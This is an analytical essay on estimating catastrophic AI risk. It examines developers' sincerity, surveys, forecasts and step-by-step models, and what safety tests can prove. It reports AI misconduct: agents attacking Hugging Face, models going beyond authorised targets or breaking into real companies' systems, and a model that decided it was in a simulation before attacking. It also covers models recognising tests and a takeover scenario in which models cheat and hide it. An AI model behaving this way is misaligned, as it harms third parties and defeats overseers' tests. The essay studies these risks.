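On 5 October, three weeks before the prospectus appeared, the New York City Council questioned representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta under oath. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX's AI division sent nobody despite a subpoena. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked each witness to quantify the risk in the worst case, and none of them gave a figure. Google's Alice Friend said that no rigorous method for a reliable estimate existed yet, according to World Journal's *4大AI巨頭代表視訊出席公聽會 拒為災難風險定概率*. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) quotes her as adding, "I also don't think it matters whether it's 1% or 10% or 20%", and saying that none of those levels was "remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer flippant.

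Friend's answer is defensible, because nobody has a tested method for estimating such a risk, and companies can be aware of a risk without being able to estimate it. Dwyer's answer is, if anything, mild evidence of awareness. Speaking under oath for OpenAI, she could have called the danger negligible, but instead she called a 1% chance unacceptable. When Menin then asked which companies carried insurance for such a catastrophe, nobody raised a hand. That fits Anthropic's prospectus, which warns that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

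The physicist Richard Feynman met a similar refusal in 1986, while investigating the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. He asked three engineers and their manager to write down the probability that a main engine failure would end a flight early. The engineers' answers were roughly 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, but said 1 in 100,000 when Feynman pressed him. Menin might have learned more by asking whether the risk was above or below 1 in 1,000, or what level of risk would make the company stop.

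### Are the warnings marketing?

If the warnings are insincere, most of this evidence loses its value. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that talk of extinction has distracted politicians from documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. He writes that tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by calling for more research, whereas AI executives advertise enormous future harms that supposedly only they can prevent. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, similarly says in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that the focus on existential risk pushes aside present dangers such as the use of AI in warfare.

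Someone who claims that executives warn of extinction only as marketing can't also accuse them of recklessness about that risk, since an executive who privately thinks extinction is impossible isn't consciously disregarding it. The executive may be misleading the public, but that is a separate accusation.

| What to check | If the warnings are marketing | If the warnings are sincere |
|---|---|---|
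| Costly acts | The company gives up little that it wanted | It sacrifices revenue or time because of the danger |
| Private statements | Insiders dismiss the danger among themselves | They say much the same in private |
| Timing | Warnings grow when the company needs money | They start before there is anything to sell and follow new evidence |
| Regulation | The company wants rules that hurt its competitors or never take effect | It wants rules that bind itself, and backs real bills |

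The sacrifices developers have made for safety are real but limited. Late in September OpenAI held back a new model after poor results in safety evaluations, and Altman signalled that the company would not go ahead with its share offering amid mounting safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The offering might have valued OpenAI at more than $1 trillion, so a wish for publicity would be an odd reason to postpone it. But three weeks earlier Nolan had reported that the schedule had already slipped towards 2027, so safety may not have been the only reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, is unimpressed by the sacrifices so far. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) proposes a test that companies could not pass through public relations, which is whether the trend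 lines of their progress towards automating AI research bend downwards, as they will if the companies are really slowing down.

The few private statements that outsiders have seen suggest that developers' stated worries about AI are sincere. Altman's email to Musk is one, although he had a reason to sound worried. Hubinger and Coxon, who disagree about whether to work at Anthropic, both say that people there believe in the danger. Hubinger also volunteered that the company lacked a plan for superintelligence, which suggests he wasn't simply promoting it. A memo in which an executive laughed at the risk would be strong evidence against sincerity, and the lawsuits against OpenAI may yet uncover one.

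The timing of their statements is harder to interpret, but it is the opposite of what one would expect from the marketing theory. In February 2015, before he had an AI company to promote, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. As money came in, he and Amodei sounded more optimistic. Altman's 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* doesn't mention extinction, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published the same autumn, is mainly about AI's benefits.

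The warnings grew stronger again in 2026. In January, Amodei wrote in an essay of nearly 20,000 words (The Irish Times, 2026) that humanity "needs to wake up". Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 on 1 June, and the strongest warnings came in September, when investors were already reading the draft prospectus. Sceptics may find that timing suspicious, but sincere executives would also have had new reasons to speak up then, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and Coxon had resigned in early September.

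Anthropic does better on regulation than the sceptics' theory suggests. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving governments the legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June would require frontier developers to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency. Its revenue and spending thresholds are meant to capture very large developers, so the rules would bind Anthropic too. The thresholds also make David Sacks's complaint that the company wants to shut out competitors less plausible for start-ups, though mid-sized competitors might still find such rules harder to comply with than large companies would.

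A company risks little by asking, however, when the president has dismissed the danger as a hoax and is unlikely to grant the request. Its response to a bill that might pass reveals more about what it believes. In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic objected to the first version but wrote, after amendments, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it.

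The record is consistent with developers believing in the danger and also using it to their advantage. The evidence that they are sincere is strongest for Anthropic and for Altman early on, and weaker for any single speech made during a share offering. But a chief executive who warns of extinction partly to impress investors may still be aware of the risk, and this part of the charge of recklessness requires only awareness.

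### Who speaks, and what the Shuttle managers believed

Insiders who go public are not a random sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 1,000 researchers and 100 of them are gravely worried. If 5% of the worried researchers speak out but only one in 900 of the others does, the public hears from six people, five of them alarmed, even though 90% of the company's researchers are fairly calm. Subpoenas don't remove this selection bias. Kokotajlo and Turner testified in New York under subpoena, but the council had picked them, presumably because both were already known as critics.

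The staff who remain are also a selected group, because people who find the work intolerably dangerous leave, and people who think the danger is a fantasy have less reason to join Anthropic. Larger samples help, but only if the assessor knows how many people declined to take part. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development, but nobody can estimate what share of the workforce agrees without knowing how many others read it and refused to sign. An anonymous survey of all staff at each company, asking about one defined outcome over one period, would be far better evidence than another resignation.

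Marks's claim about senior staff needs the same caution. Researchers who left OpenAI with concerns about developing AI safely founded Anthropic in 2021, so many of its most senior people were probably worried from the start. They may know something that junior staff don't, perhaps from unreleased models, or they may have joined earlier and never changed their minds. Comparing senior and junior staff who joined in the same year would help separate these explanations.

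The pattern was reversed at NASA, the American space agency. Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. On the managers' figure, NASA could expect to lose one Shuttle in nearly three centuries of daily launches. The programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, *Challenger* and *Columbia*. If each flight carried the same independent risk, the chance of exactly two losses was about 24% on the engineers' figure and less than one in a million on the managers'. The likelihood ratio is about 260,000 to one in favour of the engineers' figure.

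NASA's managers had a schedule to keep and strong incentives to believe a low estimate of the risk. Frontier developers also have schedules to keep, but according to Marks, their leaders believe the risk is uncomfortably high and continue anyway. If he is right, the usual explanation for an organisational disaster, that the warnings never reached the top, doesn't apply to them. The question then is whether they have a good enough reason to continue.

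The comparison doesn't show that the AI executives' figures are accurate. The engineers were credible because they had worked for years on parts that had cracked, leaked and burned, and the flight record later supported them. Hubinger's 10% concerns a kind of system that doesn't exist yet. His seniority helps him understand current models, but not a catastrophe that nobody has observed.

### Why belief is not proof, and why candour should not be a trap

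Sincere people have feared disasters that never came, so a developer's belief in a danger is evidence of that danger only to the extent that the believer has information others lack or a record of good forecasts. Agreement among colleagues adds less evidence than it appears to. Hubinger, Marks and Coxon have worked at the same company and presumably read many of the same arguments, so their statements are not three independent pieces of evidence. An assessor should record such beliefs under "knew of the risk" and estimate the risk separately.

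Accusers also tend to treat an honest statement of risk as a confession. Suppose one developer publishes an estimate that its model carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, while another builds an equally dangerous model and publishes nothing. If only public statements count as proof of awareness, accusers can show only that the first company knew of the danger. Lawyers would then advise every company to keep such estimates private, and the public would lose the warnings it most needs. American courts have long recognised a similar problem with repairs. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the defendant was at fault, partly because people might otherwise leave the hazard in place.

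An assessor should not ignore candid statements altogether, because knowledge is part of recklessness and these statements are among the best evidence of it. It is fairer to ensure that developers gain no advantage by staying silent. The extinction warning of 2023, the reports on the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's prospectus are public, so by November 2026 any frontier developer knows facts that arguably make the risk obvious, which is enough awareness under the Restatement. An assessor can ask Meta, whose witness gave no figure in New York, for its internal risk assessments on the same terms as Anthropic's. If Meta has none, that counts against it on the standard of care. If it has them but refuses to share them, the assessor should leave its awareness open and not count the missing evidence in its favour.

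## Estimating the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate its probability by counting past cases, as insurers do for house fires. People have instead surveyed researchers, run forecasting tournaments, broken the catastrophe into steps and compared AI with things that have a track record. Their estimates range from less than one in a million to near certainty. Some of that spread is real disagreement about AI, but much of it exists because people were answering different questions.

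### Surveys of AI researchers

The most quoted survey figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that polled AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 (15%) replied. It asked some of them how likely advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

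AI Impacts collected its next set of answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. The median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% without much change in opinion. AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few people from the frontier developers, because those companies now publish less in the venues it samples from.

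Changing the wording of the question can produce incoherent estimates. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions, which its *FAQ* reproduces. The general version and a version limited to the next 100 years both had a median of 5%. The third version covered only disasters caused by people failing to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. These disasters can't be more probable than disasters caused by advances in AI in general, because they are a subset of them. No individual respondent was inconsistent, since each saw only one version. Presumably mentioning a specific cause made a disaster easier to imagine.

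The 2024 respondents disagreed even more about dates. AI Impacts asked some of them when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and they said 2042. It asked others when every occupation could be automated, and they said 2098. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents did not base their answers on a settled view of the future.

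Low response rates are a more familiar worry. Across the three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. Depending on how the people who ignored the invitation would have answered, the share of all invited researchers who hold that view could be anywhere from about 5% to about 95%, though neither extreme is plausible. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, notes in the FAQ that the invitation doesn't mention risk, and that in 2023 people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that worried researchers did not drive the result. It also suggests that the estimates probably don't reflect much thought, since they hardly depend on how much someone has thought about the question.

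Survey results can depend heavily on who chooses to attend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when organisers of a public event at Harvard asked the audience nearly the same question before the talks began, the median answer fell between 40% and 60%. The question differed slightly and the event took place more than two years after the 2023 survey, but most of the difference between the two results probably reflects who goes to such an event.

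Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to answer, arguing that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective," according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Another survey supports his point about emphasis. It let more than 4,000 AI researchers name any concern, and only 3% put existential risk first, Portfolio reports. But someone can think that extinction has a 10% chance and still spend most days worrying about something else. The surveys refute the claim that people in the field see no danger, but they are poor evidence for any particular figure.

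### Forecasting panels

Forecasters can at least have a track record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on questions that resolve within a year or two, such as elections and wars. For several months the participants made forecasts, explained them and tried to change one another's minds, but the two groups barely converged. The median expert on AI ended with a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%.

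The superforecasters' track record doesn't show that their estimate of 0.38% is nearer the truth than the experts' 3%. In 2025, when enough of the tournament's short-term questions had resolved, the Institute found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. It also found no clear relationship between a participant's accuracy on those questions and how large a long-term risk they expected. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, so neither group's record on the subject is very reassuring. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would achieve a gold medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year.

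In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a newer panel how likely AI is to kill more than 10% of all people within a five-year period. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

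| Chance of an AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Institute describes this as roughly a fivefold difference, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold. By their own reasoning, therefore, forecasters who underestimate the pace of AI will tend to underestimate the risk too.

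The old gap between experts and superforecasters did not reappear in their forecasts of a smaller disaster. For an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. The Institute's summary gives no superforecaster median for the much larger catastrophe, so these forecasts don't show that the two groups now agree about the probability of mass death. They may agree on how often AI will cause accidents but disagree about whether an accident could grow to that size.

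*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. Assuming that organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons development. Assuming practical precautions, they still put five risks above 10%.

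These figures look far worse than the Institute's 1% by 2030, but Saeri and colleagues set a much lower bar for a catastrophe. More than a million deaths would qualify, and so would more than $100 billion in financial losses, which Hurricane Katrina caused in 2005. The experts gave no overall probability of catastrophe, although NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports the study as finding a 10% chance that AI systems will cause catastrophic harm. Readers can't calculate an overall probability from the 24 ratings either. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but these risks overlap heavily, since an AI-designed bioweapon could fall under several of them. The study's 95% confidence interval around its highest figure, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much the panel's average might have varied with different experts. The true probability could be much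 further from the average than this range suggests.

### Step-by-step models

A more transparent method is to list everything that would have to happen, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the estimates. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first circulated in 2021, to estimate the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070.

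| Step, assuming all the steps above it | Carlsmith's figure | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Building such AI so that it doesn't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building a version that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
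| Some of the systems in use do seek power this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

This method is useful because critics have to say which step is wrong, and because the estimate is easy to update. Someone who thinks in 2026 that the first two steps are practically certain, but accepts the other four figures, gets 9.9%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

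The total depends heavily on the estimate for each step, though. Six steps at 60% each give about 5%, while six at 90% give 53%, and few people can say with confidence which figure better describes a future technology. Carlsmith's reviewers estimated the same steps, and their totals ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to above 77% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Soares and others argue that long chains also bias the total downward, because people hesitate to put any single step near 100% and forget that a disaster can arrive by a route that isn't on the list. A list of six things that must all go right for humanity to survive would understate the chance of survival in the same way.

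Paul Christiano made a newer argument of this kind in November 2026 in the Hinton Lectures, a series of three public talks. He helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, led safety at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he spoke only for himself. In his account, AI soon starts automating AI research, leading to enormous numbers of agents better than the best people at almost everything. Training rewards high scores, so models increasingly cheat and deceive to get them, and punishing the cheating sometimes teaches them to hide it. Enough of these agents might treat people as an obstacle and be able to overpower them. He thinks there is a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years.

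Unlike Carlsmith, he doesn't multiply probabilities to reach his estimate. He says that no quantitative model or reference class can supply a number, and that any figure is somebody's subjective opinion. His own is "something like a coin flip", but only if people build AI as quickly as they can and in the easiest way. He doesn't expect them to, so he hopes the true risk is much lower, although he thinks it would still be exceptionally high under realistic policies. His host, Rob Wiblin, loosened the condition when he introduced the lectures, saying the risk is perhaps as high as 50% "if we don't take significant additional precautions", and a headline would probably omit the condition altogether.

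To turn a conditional estimate into an overall one, the assessor also needs the probability that the condition holds and the risk if it doesn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 40% chance that developers take the fastest path, and that the risk of takeover is 10% if they don't. The overall risk is then 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10%, or 26%. Someone who agrees with Christiano's 50% estimate but expects strong regulation could report a much lower overall risk.

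### Reference classes

A reference class is a group of past cases that resemble the one in question. With a good one, a forecaster can estimate a probability by counting how often the outcome occurred. But it is hard to decide which past cases an AI catastrophe resembles. One possible class is earlier scares about new technology, such as the fear that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and many of these were false alarms. Another is the arrival of a more capable species among less capable ones, as when the Neanderthals died out after modern humans arrived. Both comparisons are relevant, but each leaves out what makes the other persuasive.

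The same record of survival can give very different probabilities of catastrophe, depending on when the count of years starts. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, if *n* years have passed without an event, the chance of at least one in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). If the count starts with the first *Homo sapiens*, about 300,000 years ago, the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years is 0.003%. If it starts in 1945, when people first used a weapon that might one day end civilisation, the chance is 11%. If it starts with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the chance is 67%.

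Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only observe a history in which humanity has survived. An assessor can still use reference classes to test a claim. If a developer's optimistic estimate matches only the reference class of false alarms, the developer should explain why AI belongs in that class.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

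Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not rely on any of these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a credible probability needs either a reference class, as in car insurance, or a well-tested theory, as when astronomers calculate the path of an asteroid. Forecasts of human extinction from AI have neither, so they are personal judgements that look like measurements. A forecaster's good record on elections doesn't make these forecasts reliable, because nobody can score forecasts of a one-off event, and ordinary scoring can hardly distinguish forecasters who are right about very rare events from those who overstate the probability a hundredfold. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government needs reasons its citizens can examine before it restricts what they do. They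 prefer policies that would be worth having even if the extinction risk were negligible.

Grace replies in the FAQ that decision makers can't avoid guessing. A government that leaves a technology alone is betting on its harms and benefits just as much as one that regulates it, though it doesn't say so. Suppose, for example, that inspections would delay new medicines, causing 100,000 deaths, and would cut the risk of human extinction by a tenth. On average, the inspections would prevent more deaths than they cause if the risk is above 1 in 8,000, because a tenth of 1/8,000 of eight billion people is 100,000. A minister who rejects them because they would cause too many deaths is acting as if the risk is lower than that, even if she has never estimated it.

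I think the reply succeeds in showing that a decision commits the minister to one side of a threshold, but not that she can use a survey median to determine which side is correct. The other two figures in the example are guesses as well. Grace herself says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and that they warrant urgent further analysis more than action on the exact numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't help an accused company either, because if nobody can estimate the risk, the company can't reassure anyone by calling it acceptably small, just as an accuser can't base a charge on the 10% figure.

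### Checking a figure before using it

Most misuse of these numbers comes from leaving out part of the question, such as which outcome is being estimated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), and warns that the people on such lists mean different things by "doom". Another common omission is which group gave the estimate. Saeri and colleagues write that the tournament's forecasters put the probability of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, but that was the experts' figure, and the superforecasters' was about an eighth of that.

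The annual risk implied by an estimate depends on the period it covers. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1.05% a year (0.9895^10 ≈ 0.9). Hubinger's September estimate of over 10% was for the next decade. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which had little more than four years left. A 10% risk spread evenly over that period is about 2.4% a year, more than twice as high. Some estimates have no date, such as the extinction risk of about 50% that *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) attributes to Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

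An estimate can depend on which policies the forecaster assumes. The same source reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Low estimates can have unstated conditions too. Some of the Institute's forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. A company that cites their figures to argue against such laws is relying on estimates that are low partly because those forecasters expected the laws to pass.

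*Are the sources independent?* An assessor should count a figure once if several people may have got it from the same place. Ten per cent, for example, is a common estimate. It was the median in the 2024 survey, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, told the BBC in September that a 10% chance within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", just after saying that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models and got a median of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. If the models were independent experts, their average would be precise to within about 0.3 of a percentage point either way. But they learned from much the same text, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that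 they probably repeat what people have written, including published polls. People who read the same polls can do this too.

The main estimates look less contradictory when the missing parts of the question are put back.

| Who | Outcome | By when | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No limit | None | 10% (median) |
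| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Slow or rapid progress | 2% or 10% |
| Delphi experts, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | Late 2030 | No new precautions | 21.5% (mean) |
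| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | None | 5% |
| The "coin flip", November 2026 | AI takeover, with or without extinction | Not stated | Fastest and easiest development | About 50% |

### Pooling estimates that disagree

Some disagreement remains even when two people answer the same question, and the usual response is to average their answers. For small probabilities, different ways of averaging give very different results. Suppose one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%. The ordinary average is 5.05%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The experts' odds are 1/9 and 1/999. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives odds of about 0.0105, or a probability of about 1.0%.

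The ordinary average is appropriate if one of the two experts is right and the assessor can't tell which. There is then a 50% chance that the risk is 10%, and that possibility accounts for almost all the expected deaths. The geometric mean is better if both experts are making noisy estimates of the same quantity and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. But a single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers are, and AI Impacts' surveys contain such answers.

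An accuser will be tempted to use the ordinary average and a company the geometric mean, so anyone who reports a pooled figure should say how they got it. The choice matters less for the tournament, since 3% and 0.38% pool to 1.7% by the first method and 1.1% by the second. When two estimates are as far apart as 10% and 0.1%, I would rather see both than any average. A single pooled number would also hide the disagreement in the 2024 survey, where a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* concludes from that survey that the field "can't agree on anything".

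### Stating a range and testing the charge at its low end

A usable range specifies the outcome, the date, the assumed policy and whose judgement each end reflects. The claim sheet on Anthropic, for example, concerns a catastrophe by the end of 2030. For the death of about a tenth of humanity, the 2026 expert panel gives a low end of 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. For loss of control, Christiano thinks the risk within three years is high, and a few insiders would put it at tens of per cent. The assessor can report these estimates without choosing a midpoint, then ask whether the accusation still holds at the low end of the range.

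Even the low estimate probably makes the risk substantial. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so a 0.08% chance of losing at least that many people amounts to at least 640,000 deaths on average. That figure is for AI as a whole. If one company's training and internal use accounted for a tenth of the risk, a share invented here for illustration, its part would be at least 64,000 deaths, which would be strange to call trivial. The estimate also depends on AI still being only an assistant in 2030. A developer that is trying to automate AI research is working to make that assumption false, so it can't fairly cite the estimate in its defence.

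The charge of recklessness does not hold under every estimate of the risk. Thorstad puts the probability of catastrophe between 2021 and 2070 at 0.00002%, which works out to an average of about 1,600 deaths even if the catastrophe would kill everyone. If he is right, it is a mistake to accuse developers of gambling with human survival.

Whether a developer is justified in taking the risk depends more on the estimate. At 10%, it would need an extraordinary reason to continue. At 0.1%, it could argue with some force that new medicines might save more people than the risk would kill on average. An accuser therefore has to defend a fairly high estimate to argue that a company should have stopped training, but can accept the panel's lowest figure and still have a case under the Restatement that the company skipped a cheap precaution.

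## Reading tests and incidents as evidence

Unlike surveys and forecasts, which record what people think about AI, tests and incidents are evidence of what AI systems do. So companies cite the tests their models passed, and their accusers cite incidents in which agents escaped. A passed test proves less than most people assume, and how much an incident proves depends on why it happened.

### What a clean record can prove

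Suppose a developer gives an AI agent *n* tasks and the agent never does anything dangerous. If the true chance of a dangerous act is *p* per task and the tasks are independent, the chance of this record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would have given the record less than a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. After 300 clean tasks, the developer can rule out a rate of dangerous acts above about 1%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million clean tasks.

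After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and its successor Astra, released in September, did so in 0% of cases. That is a large improvement, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of cases. If there were, hypothetically, 300, Astra's true rate could still be 1%. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the July attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). If 20,000 agents faced such tasks, a 1% rate would mean about 200 of them going beyond their authorised target.

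Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* mentions a larger sample of ordinary use, in which OpenAI scanned "tens of millions" of records of coding agents at work and found no high-severity incident. If there were 30 million independent records (an assumed figure), the rule of three would put the rate below one in ten million, which is good evidence that ordinary coding agents rarely do anything drastic. But the scan counts only the incidents it detects, so if it misses half of them, the limit doubles. And if users generate another 30 million records every month (also assumed), even a limit of one in ten million would allow three high-severity incidents a month.

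A small review can easily miss rare failures. In July Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into real companies' systems, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a review of 20,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 43% chance of finding no break-ins, and Anthropic could then have reported a clean record in good faith.

The problem is older than AI. In the 1993 paper *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how anyone could show that a program almost never fails. Airliner regulators wanted the chance of a catastrophic failure to be below about one in a billion per flying hour. Suppose someone starts with no idea of a program's failure rate and watches it run for *t* hours without failing. They can then give it only an even chance of running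 another *t* hours without failing. (The chance of it lasting *s* more hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*).) Supporting a claim of one in a billion this way takes around a billion hours of testing, or more than 100,000 years. Running many copies at once helps, but not nearly enough. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other grounds for confidence, such as good engineering practice and a record of fixing bugs, and concluded that even combining all of them would not be enough to support such a claim.

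### Why tests of AI prove less than this

Those calculations assume that the system under test stays the same and that the tests resemble its actual use. Flight software comes much closer to meeting those conditions than a language model does.

One obstacle is evaluation awareness, which is a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of transcripts. For Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected users in April 2026, researchers also looked for suspicion in the network's internal activity and found signs of it in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, according to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of its samples from Astra at high reasoning effort, Forkast reports.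 Each figure comes from a different method, so together they don't show a trend, but all three are too high to ignore.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Anthropic writes that its Mythos 5 model's awareness of being tested is "significant, and not always verbalized". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi quotes a similar finding about an earlier model and predicts that future models will recognise more tests but mention it less. A drop in how often models mention being tested could therefore be bad news.

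If Astra behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it does recognise 41.1% of them, only about 59% of the clean results are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The rule of three's upper bound on the rate of bad behaviour then rises from 3/*n* to about 5/*n*, which is still usable. But this calculation assumes that the model recognises dangerous and harmless tests equally often, and a test that offers it a chance to escape may be easier to recognise than one that asks it to fix a spreadsheet. If the model recognised every escape test, no number of clean results would show whether it would take a real chance to escape.

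Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In one of the breaches Anthropic found, Mythos 5 at first reasoned that its planned attack would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and went ahead. An assessor therefore can't assume that every test makes a model look safer than it is.

Test conditions can affect results more than the model does. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in one test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used for the public ChatGPT. The failure rate of a model tested without these protections therefore exaggerates the danger to ordinary users. It is a better guide to the danger inside the developer's own laboratory, where staff may run models without them.

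A good result on one test may also be a poor guide to results on another. OpenAI's test gave 0% for Astra, but Forkast reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models, found that Astra could carry out attacks on software projects in simulated environments. These results don't contradict each other, because a model that can attack won't necessarily do so unasked. But someone who had seen only the 0% might have badly underestimated the harm Astra could do in a different setting.

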